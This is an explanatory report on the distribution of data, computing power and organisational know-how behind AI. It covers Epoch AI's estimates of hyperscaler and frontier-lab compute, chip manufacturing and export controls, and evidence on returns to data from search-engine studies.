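# Who owns the data, computing power and organisational know-how behind AI, and who gains from them

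## What are data, compute and organisational capital, and what is a return on them?

Data, compute and organisational capital are assets that firms use together with artificial intelligence (AI). Data means the digital records a firm can use to train, adapt or run an AI system. Compute means computing power, which comes from the chips and data centres used to train and run these systems. Organisational capital means the routines, processes, skills and know-how that let a firm get value from a technology it has. Economists call these complementary assets because they are worth more when a firm uses them with AI.

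Data, compute and organisational capital matter for inequality because they are hard to get, while AI itself may be fairly easy to get. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that AI tools narrow the gap between weak and strong workers on many tasks, since a novice and an expert get much the same draft from the same prompt. On their account, the value that skill used to earn then moves to assets that AI cannot replicate, which firms hold far more unequally than people hold skills. They use a model to propose this mechanism and leave open whether inequality will rise overall.

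### One insurer, three assets

When storms cut the power in Australia, policyholders claim for spoiled food, usually for less than A$500. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz began to process these claims with Project Nemo, a set of seven AI agents (programs that each carry out a step of a job with little supervision). One agent plans the work and another monitors data security. Four others check the policy, the weather on the day, signs of fraud and the amount due, and the last writes a summary for a human claims handler, who decides whether to pay. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that processing and settlement time fell by 80 per cent, though this is the company's own figure and covers only one narrow class of small claims. Any insurer that built a similar system would need the same kinds of resources.

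An insurer using AI to process claims would need data, namely policy records for the system to read and, if it wanted to tune the fraud check, past claims. It would also need compute, which it could rent from a cloud company. Finally, it would need the redesigned workflow, which includes the order of the checks, the rule that a person makes the final decision, and staff who know which claims are simple enough to hand over to the system. A rival could license the same AI model and still lack this workflow.

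Data and organisational capital are intangible capital, which is productive capital without a physical form. *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as information that must be stored in a computer, a document or a person. Compute is tangible capital.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook behind GDP figures, is the first edition to recognise data explicitly as a produced asset. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* defines data as information that someone produces by observing things and recording them digitally, and that brings an economic benefit in production. This definition covers an insurer's record of a storm claim but not the storm itself. When a firm produces data for its own use, statisticians value the data at what it cost to make, which may be very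 different from what it earns.

### Sharing, renting, copying and ageing

| | Data | Compute | Organisational capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can many use it at once? | Yes | No | Partly |
| Can a firm rent it? | Yes, by licence | Yes, by the hour or for years | Seldom; a franchise comes closest |
| Can a rival copy it? | Easily, given access | No, it has to get more chips | Slowly, often by hiring the people |
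| How fast does it lose value? | Five years by statistical convention | Disputed: from two or three years to six or more | Unevenly; some of it leaves with key staff |

Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. Data is nonrival, because any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images, whereas every warehouse needs its own forklifts (Jones and Tonetti, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, 2019). Chips are rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that while one user is running a piece of hardware, nobody else can use that same computing power. Know-how falls in between, and Crouzet and colleagues represent the degree of sharing with a number from 0 to 1. A whole firm can use payroll software at once, but some of what key employees know is lost when it is passed from one office to another.

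Data is nonrival, but a firm can still encrypt its data and keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms will often do so for fear of helping a competitor, even where wide use would benefit society. According to *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), the value of a non-exclusive data licence may also fall with every further licence the owner grants, presumably because buyers pay partly to have data their rivals lack.

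Owners of organisational capital struggle to keep it within the firm. In the model of Crouzet and colleagues, a firm that writes its methods down can use them in more places and raise money against them more easily, but the methods also become easier to imitate. An AI claims system writes methods down in this sense, because it turns the judgement of experienced handlers into software that the firm can run anywhere and keep when staff leave. If the model is right, this may strengthen shareholders' claim on the know-how relative to that of staff, while also making the know-how easier for competitors to copy.

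Compute has the most developed rental market of the three. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides this market into rentals of under three months, contracts of up to about three years, and four- to five-year deals in which AI labs take 24,000 chips or more at a time. An insurer that owns no chips can therefore rent some to get started, if any are available. The price of a one-year contract for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and by then many providers had sold out.

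Cloud companies and some investors disagree about how long a chip keeps its value. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres, write their chips off over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes an investor who thinks the chips' real economic life is much shorter. The short-seller Michael Burry puts it at two to three years. He estimates that adopting the shorter life could change the big cloud companies' reported earnings by a total of more than $176 billion over several years, the National Law Review reports. The companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own.

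Rental prices so far count against Burry's argument. *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's older H100 scarce*, a Korean news report (Jeong, 2026), puts the hourly price of an H100 at $3.28 in early September 2026, up 22 per cent in a month. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips that date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. But these prices reflect a shortage. They show that old chips stay valuable while new ones are scarce, and are weak evidence of what old chips will be worth if supply catches up.

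The five-year life for data is a default that the task team recommends to countries with no better information, not a finding. Organisational capital goes out of date when better methods appear, or disappears when the people who have it leave, but it does not wear out.

### Complements, elasticities and rent

Two inputs are loosely called complements when more of one makes the other more useful. Economists also have a stricter test, based on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI processing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to claims handlers' time. If the insurer responds by raising its ratio of AI processing to handlers' time by more than 1 per cent, the elasticity is above one and the two are substitutes; if it raises the ratio by less, they are complements.

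The strict test concerns how the insurer's spending is split between AI and the other input. When AI gets cheaper, its share rises if the other input is a substitute and falls if it is a complement, so cheap AI could make good claims records more lucrative. But an asset can pass the loose test and fail the strict one, and it takes evidence to know which applies.

Output elasticity is a different number. It is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay put:

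$$\eta = \frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \ln K}$$

where Y is output and K the amount of the asset. If η is 0.3, then 10 per cent more of the asset gives about 3 per cent more output, and doubling it gives about 23 per cent more (2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23). Chen and Meng's model turns on the assumption that AI raises η for complementary assets.

The user cost of an asset is what its owner gives up each year in finance, upkeep and lost value. Economic rent, as Crouzet and colleagues define it, is whatever the asset earns above that cost. If a claims workflow saves an insurer A$5 million a year and costs A$2 million a year to finance and keep current, the rent is A$3 million. The dispute over how long chips last matters because it changes their user cost. A $30,000 chip loses $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 if it lasts three, so the same rental income can include a substantial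 economic rent or none.

Crouzet and colleagues cite an estimate that rents on intangibles accounted for about 15 per cent of the growth in US firms' total value in the mid-1980s and up to 40 per cent in 2015, depending on how broadly one counts intangibles. They also warn that if many firms try and most fail, the survivors can earn large rents even though the expected rent for a firm starting out was zero. A study of only the insurers whose AI projects worked will therefore overstate the return on the asset.

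### Unequal returns to whom?

"Inequality in returns" can refer to firms' profits, workers' pay or households' income from capital, and these need not move together.

The gap in profits between firms depends on how much of an asset each firm holds and how much each unit earns. If one insurer has 91 units of data and another has one, and both earn a 10 per cent return, their incomes from the data are 9.1 and 0.1. This gap exists even if AI does not give larger holders a higher return per unit, and it is wider if AI does.

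A claims handler at the successful insurer may earn more than one who does the same job elsewhere, depending on rent-sharing, the part of a firm's extra profit that it passes on as higher pay. In Chen and Meng's model, pay becomes more equal within each firm, because AI evens out performance, but less equal between firms.

Households' capital income (dividends, interest, gains on shares) depends on who owns the firms. If every household owned the same share of every company, gaps between companies' profits could widen without making capital income less equal. But ownership is unequal. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) says the top tenth of households hold 59 per cent of US wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3 per cent.

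### Measuring concentration

Barr's 59 per cent is a top share, meaning the fraction of a total held by the largest holders. It is the simplest measure of concentration, but its usefulness depends on what is counted. IT Brief UK reports that five insurers, including Allianz, account for 48 per cent of the industry's well-documented AI use cases. That figure covers only what insurers disclose, so a company that has superb data but discloses little would not show up in it.

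The Gini coefficient takes in every holder. It runs from 0, where all hold the same, to about 1, where one holds everything. For n firms with holdings x it is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of firms, divided by n times the total holding:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

If one of ten firms holds 91 per cent of an asset and the other nine hold 1 per cent each, the Gini is 0.81. The gap between firms is 90 percentage points in the nine pairs that include the large firm and zero in the other 36 pairs, so the gaps add up to 810. The Gini is that sum divided by 1,000, which is the number of firms times their total share of 100.

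If 90 firms that hold none of the asset are added, the top firm still has 91 per cent, but the Gini rises to 0.98. A Gini for data or compute therefore depends heavily on whether it covers every firm in the economy or only those that hold some, and two studies can report different figures for that reason alone. A Gini may also come from a model rather than a direct measurement. Chen and Meng got theirs, 0.909 for complementary assets, by adjusting their model until it matched six published statistics on such things as wages and market shares, none of which is a count of data, chips or know-how.

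### Who ends up with the money

One firm may own an asset, another control it and a third use it. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement for chips in which a specialist cloud company owns them, a hyperscaler signs a long contract for them, and an AI lab buys the capacity from the hyperscaler and does the computing. Counting chips by owner would therefore give a different answer about who has compute than counting them by user.

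A discussion paper from the UN Statistics Division treats whoever collects and stores a data record as its economic owner, so the record of an insurance claim for spoiled food belongs to the insurer, not the person whose food spoiled. The economist Hal Varian has suggested that access to data may matter more than ownership, because many people can use the same data at once. Jones and Tonetti reply that ownership is likely to affect who gets access.

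Ownership of organisational capital is hard to define, because a firm cannot own its staff. In *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou treat shareholders and key employees as sharing the returns from it, with the split depending on what those employees could get elsewhere. This makes firms with more organisational capital riskier to own, and they find that average returns at these firms are 4.6 per cent higher.

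Suppose an AI claims system saves an insurer A$10 million a year. Part of that goes first in fees to the cloud company and the AI developer, as returns on their assets. If rival insurers have similar systems, competition passes some of the saving to customers as lower premiums. The rest is extra profit before any pay rises, and the insurer's employees may bargain for part of it, most successfully if they are hard to replace. Shareholders, including households that own shares directly or through funds and pensions, get what remains as dividends or a higher share price. Pay and profit are hard to separate here, because firms pay many of their most skilled people partly in shares. A claims handler with a pension fund may gain a little through both pay and shares, while a household with no shares and no job at such a firm gets, at most, a cheaper policy.

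## Who owns the world's AI computing power?

An insurer that rents chips to process claims pays part of its savings to the chips' owner, usually a large American technology company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, data centres and money behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the same shares as about two-thirds and about 60 per cent, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

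Google is the largest owner. It had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. The other four got most of their computing power from Nvidia.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Technology companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sales. It first estimates how many chips the companies that design them sold, using those companies' reported revenue and estimates of average prices.

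It is harder to tell who bought them. Nvidia discloses only that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The institute divides that half using analysts' estimates, such as Bloomberg's, which attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3 per cent to Meta. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures implied that Meta took about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a rush to buy AI hardware. That seemed wrong, so the institute raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

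The last step puts different chips on one scale, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (simple low-precision sums) per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

This unit measures a chip's theoretical performance, but actual performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimates can also change a lot when a company discloses new information. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own numbers.

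Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the total, which leaves nearly a quarter for everyone else. Nobody outside the industry has a full breakdown of that quarter, but it includes national laboratories, firms that buy their own chips, government-supported "sovereign AI" projects, and "neoclouds", which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud. Epoch AI notes that sovereign AI projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but that companies appear to own most of these projects. The data exclude chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly.

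A chip is counted in the data when its seller books the revenue, which may be months before anyone switches it on. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

The 71 per cent figure covers the period only to the end of 2025, because the institute had not finalised its figures for the next quarter. Chip sales since then provide mixed evidence. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, up 110 per cent in a year. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscale customers. The other $47.5 billion, from AI clouds, industry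 and other enterprises, was up 195 per cent. Sales to hyperscale customers must therefore have grown by only about 70 per cent, so their share of new Nvidia chips fell.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI. Google may not own all of these, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. The five hyperscalers' share could now be somewhat above or below 71 per cent.

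### Owning chips and using them

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, are mostly not the companies that own the most chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any. Google and Meta own a great many, but their AI laboratories have to share them with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five developers were using at the end of 2025:

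| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90 per cent range | Where the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, perhaps with some rented |
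| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 per cent of the compute in operation if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and 51 per cent if only 12 million were. The lower total assumes slower installation, however, which would also reduce the figures for Google and Meta. OpenAI's share would be 11 per cent of the higher total or 15 per cent of the lower one. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent and the five together at "probably" under half, a qualification that the 51 per cent figure makes necessary.

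The estimate for Google DeepMind involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent overall, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million. DeepMind could have had well under what OpenAI had if its true share was a third, or well over if it was two-thirds.

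The evidence for Anthropic is also weak, because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI was seeking investment and had an interest in how its rival looked. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Satellite evidence gives the capacity figure a little support, since one campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

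Much of the compute that frontier developers do not use goes to less visible work. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other chips run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or systems for biology, images and sound. Companies can therefore earn a return on compute without a chatbot, and Google and Meta probably earn a good part of theirs from advertising.

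### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips in three steps.

The first adjusts the power figure. OpenAI may have meant the power drawn by its computing equipment alone or by whole buildings, including cooling. The institute gives the equipment-only reading a 90 per cent chance, which multiplies the median by 0.99. It also allows for errors in OpenAI's number, which multiplies the median by 1.04. Together, these changes raise the figure from 1,900 megawatts to about 1,950.

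A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other equipment add about 14 per cent, for a total of 1,453 watts. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s. The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but can do 2.53 times as many operations as an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

Finally, the calculation needs the mix of old and new chips, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The institute assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales at about that time, with a delay of roughly one quarter for installation. The resulting average is about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

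$$1{,}950 \text{ MW} \times 890 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.74 \text{ million H100e}$$

The estimate would have been 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and 2.4 million if they were all GB200s. However, an independent check gives a result similar to the original estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at that year's rental prices. Neither method seems to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could increase the total by as much as a quarter.

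### What developers and owners are spending in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spends less, but its spending is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that it is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

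Anthropic pays a competitor for some of its computing power. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. It has also committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. In return, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon would then earn rent on the chips and own part of the company paying it, which makes it hard to separate the return on compute from the return on AI models.

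The hyperscalers are spending far more than this on construction and equipment. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion. Plans have since grown, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) listed about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI chips, since Amazon's figure also covers warehouses, and it is unclear whether the spending will pay off. But very few companies can attempt to spend on this scale.

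OpenAI and Anthropic's demand for computing power is growing faster than world supply. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the two developers keep adding compute faster than that, their share of the total will rise, and some forecasts show them using most of the world's compute within about five years.

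### Who designs and makes the chips

The hyperscalers' spending goes largely to Nvidia. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the 20 million sold by the whole industry. Google's TPUs made up most of the rest, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had smaller shares.

Nvidia appears to earn a large economic rent, judging by its profits. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, which means that every $100 of goods sold cost the company about $25. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the following quarter, however.

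The companies that make the parts of an AI chip also gain from this, but they share a much smaller sum. Epoch AI estimates that four leading chip designers together spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, including processor manufacturing, memory and packaging. Nvidia alone took in roughly $200 billion from data centres that year. The difference is not all profit, because Nvidia also sells servers and networking equipment and pays for research. Even so, the designers seem to keep most of the money.

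Manufacturing is highly concentrated too. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for Nvidia, Google and most other designers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI found that this memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, limited chip output in 2025, while processor factories did not.

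By May 2026 chip production was limiting the expansion of AI computing power, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. New factories take years to build, so a company that has already reserved factory output has an advantage that competitors cannot quickly match. Nvidia has reserved a large amount, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, secwatch.observer reports. These commitments protect Nvidia's customers from shortages, but they probably also leave less capacity for rival chip designers that depend on the same factories.

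### The United States, China and everyone else

Countries' shares of the world's AI compute depend on whether chips are counted by their owner's nationality or by their location. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. China's share is larger by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

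Smuggling probably explains part of this gap. The 5 per cent covers only official purchases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's total.

All other countries together host about 18 per cent of the compute, and American companies own some of that because hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the United States to keep its lead but notes that several economies in Asia and the Middle East are planning large expansions.

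American export rules are a major reason for China's small share. After the US tightened its controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, official sales paused and Huawei became China's main source of AI compute. In January 2026 the US partly reversed this policy and began to consider licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so exports on that scale would roughly double what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia does not seem to be relying on these sales, since its November forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China.

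Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries. Counts of chips by owner or location don't show this use, and US rules generally allowed it when Epoch AI studied smuggling in April 2026. Since 19 November 2026, however, the US has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule extends US controls, which had mainly limited what Chinese companies could own, to what they can use.

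### Universities and smaller firms

Private companies controlled 80 per cent of global AI compute in early 2025, according to *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, Superintelligence's newsletter summary of the study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Governments and universities together held at most a fifth, and the companies have bought heavily since.

Rental prices give a more current idea of what a university can afford. On one-year contracts, a research group with $1 million could rent about 67 H100s at October 2025 prices but only 49 at March 2026 prices. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 35,000 times as many. CNAS warns that rising chip costs may price researchers out.

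The effect on research is harder to measure. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale compute can still study small models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best systems. Cloud companies give universities free credits, but these may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider. Marciniak reviews other people's work and does not estimate how much research is lost.

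Open-weight models let universities examine models they could never have paid to train. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Running a large model still takes chips, and testing how training choices affect a frontier system takes far more. Public computing schemes can supply some of these chips.

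Instead of owning chips, smaller firms mostly pay for each use of a developer's model or rent from a cloud company. They have few large suppliers to choose from. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, although that total includes ordinary computing as well as AI. A chip shortage probably means a higher bill for a small firm that buys a finished AI service. A firm that wants to train or run its own model may find no chips to rent, because AI labs reserve so many for years ahead.

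## How unequally is data held, and how much does holding more of it help?

Epoch AI can estimate who owns the world's AI chips because a few companies design them and report their sales. There are no comparable records for data, because a firm produces most of its data in the course of business, seldom sells any of it and rarely discloses how much it has. Search engines' records of what people click on, for example, are usually proprietary. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* that this stops other researchers and public authorities from checking studies based on such records.

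Even if firms disclosed all the data they hold, their holdings would be hard to compare, because data has no common unit like the H100-equivalent for computing power. A million insurance claims and a million X-rays may take up the same disk space, but an insurer has little use for the X-rays. Adding up holdings also counts copies repeatedly. If ten companies hold the same web pages, each page is counted ten times, although the pages give none of the companies anything the others lack. Chen and Meng's modelled Gini does not measure inequality in data separately, because it covers all complementary assets together.

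### Proxies for data ownership

Researchers therefore use proxies, often a company's share of users or queries. Google has about 90 per cent of the global web search market (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026), so it presumably records a similar share of search clicks. But other companies may record some of the same clicks. Cliqz, a small, now-closed search engine, offered a browser add-on that anonymously logged what people searched for and clicked on, even on Google or Bing.

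The best proxy depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | Who can get it | Possible proxy | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can copy it, unless the website objects | Share of websites that restrict copying | Copies that developers made earlier |
| Licensed archives, such as news and books | Buyers the owner accepts | Number and price of licensing deals | Confidential terms |
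| Records of customers and operations | The firm, and perhaps its software suppliers | Number of customers | Whether the firm kept usable records |
| Traces of people using AI products | The company that runs the product | Number of users or queries | Repetition, and limits on using the data for training |

Public web text is probably the most equally held kind of data, at least among companies that can afford to train large models. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes today's models as trained on nearly everything people have written. Website owners can ask AI companies not to copy their pages, and the number that do so gives an idea of how much of the web is closing to AI training. But companies may still have copies they made earlier, so new restrictions could favour those that started early.

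Publishers can also sell AI developers the right to train on their archives. The price is some guide to the data's value, but it may also include what the buyer would pay to avoid a lawsuit. A licence is worth less to a developer if competitors can buy it too. *Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) uses a model to show that firms with data lose some of their profit advantage as more firms get access to it.

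Farboodi, Koh and Xia note that technology firms hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to label examples for AI training. A developer with money but no customers can get expert data this way.

Customer records and traces of product use are harder to buy. A large insurer holds more claims records than a small one, and a popular chatbot receives more questions than an unpopular one, so both kinds of data are probably about as concentrated as the customers. If having more data helps a firm win customers, the concentration could grow.

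### The data feedback loop

A search engine is a simple example of how this might happen. It records which results people click and, after enough clicks on a result, moves it higher, so later users find the page faster. If people notice the improvement, more of them use the search engine, and their clicks improve it further. An insurer's claims system could work the same way, with claims handlers' corrections making it faster and more accurate, and better service attracting new policyholders.

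The economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp built this loop into a model of economic growth. In their model, data is a by-product of doing business, and firms use it to make predictions. Better predictions make a firm more productive, so it does more business and gets more data. The value of users' data may explain why some companies give their apps away. But the benefits of more data eventually diminish, because predictions can only improve until they are perfect, and old data loses value as the world changes, so accumulating data for prediction cannot keep an economy growing by itself.

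Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller have a more pessimistic model, which Klein and colleagues summarise. It assumes that user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small competitor launches a better product, the dominant firm can copy it at lower cost and win its users back. Investors expect this, so they don't fund the competitor, and the dominant firm then also has less reason to innovate.

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when the loop matters. Suppose 1 per cent more data improves a product by η per cent, and a 1 per cent better product attracts ε per cent more users, who produce data at the same rate as existing users. An initial gain in data then leads to a second gain ηε times as large, a third (ηε)² times as large, and so on. If ηε is below one, the total is:

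$$1 + \eta\varepsilon + (\eta\varepsilon)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\eta\varepsilon}$$

With η at 0.3 and ε at 0.5, a company that starts with 10 per cent more data ends up with about 11.8 per cent more. If ηε is one or higher, the gains don't shrink and one company may take the whole market.

Google and Microsoft, which both had a stake in the answer, have disagreed about how much extra data helps. Google argues that it brings only modest benefits, while Microsoft told the European Commission that the amount of data needed to build a search engine was a significant barrier to entry.

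### Diminishing returns

One reason to expect diminishing returns from more data is statistical. Suppose an insurer is estimating the average cost of a spoiled-food claim, and the standard deviation of individual claims (a measure of how much they vary) is A$150. The typical error in its estimate is A$150 divided by the square root of the number of past claims, which is A$15 with 100 claims and A$1.50 with 10,000. A hundred times as much data reduces the typical error by only A$13.50, which may not matter much for a claim of a few hundred dollars.

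Patrick Bajari and co-authors (2019) tested whether Amazon's retail forecasts improved as it observed a product for longer and as it observed more products in the same category. Schaefer and Sapi (2019) report in *Data Network Effects* that longer observation improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but observing more products had no noticeable effect.

This is good evidence about forecasting but weaker evidence about large language models, which can use what they learn from one kind of text on another. A large firm may also earn more from its data than a small one, even when the last additions barely improve its forecasts, because a slightly better forecast could be worth a lot to Amazon and almost nothing to a corner shop.

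### Common and rare searches

Holding more data can help a lot in unusual cases, though averages can hide this. An insurer with 10,000 food claims may have only three from restaurants that lost power for a week. Search engines have the same problem, since people type a few queries very often and a huge number only once or twice.

In a working paper, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the search engine Cliqz that measured how the amount of click data affects the quality of search results. In April 2020, Cliqz selected 5,000 queries from a week of searches in Germany, 1,000 from each of five popularity groups. It produced results for each query at twelve levels of data, from 0.1 per cent of its click records to all of them, without changing its algorithm. Human assessors then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for 493 of the queries, without knowing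 which search engine they came from.

Cliqz needed only about 20 per cent of its data to produce results about as good as Google's for the most popular 5 per cent of queries. For rarer queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. These queries made up 74 per cent of searches, even though people typed each of them only about once a week. Cliqz therefore wasn't competitive overall, even though extra data helped little on common queries.

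The experiment's design may exaggerate how quickly results for rare queries improve with more data. When Cliqz reduced its data, it rounded the number of clicks down, so a page with only one recorded click lost that click when the data fell by just 10 per cent. But the rounding can't explain why Cliqz did so much worse than Google on rare queries even when it used all its data.

Results for a rarely used search term may also improve when the search engine knows more about the people using it. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied this with Yahoo records, which the 2019 draft describes as covering about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. They measured quality by the share of searches that ended with a click on the top result. Among search terms that began with a share of 25 per cent and had 10,000 searches, the share rose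 by about 8 percentage points when users had longer histories and by 4.8 points when they had shorter ones.

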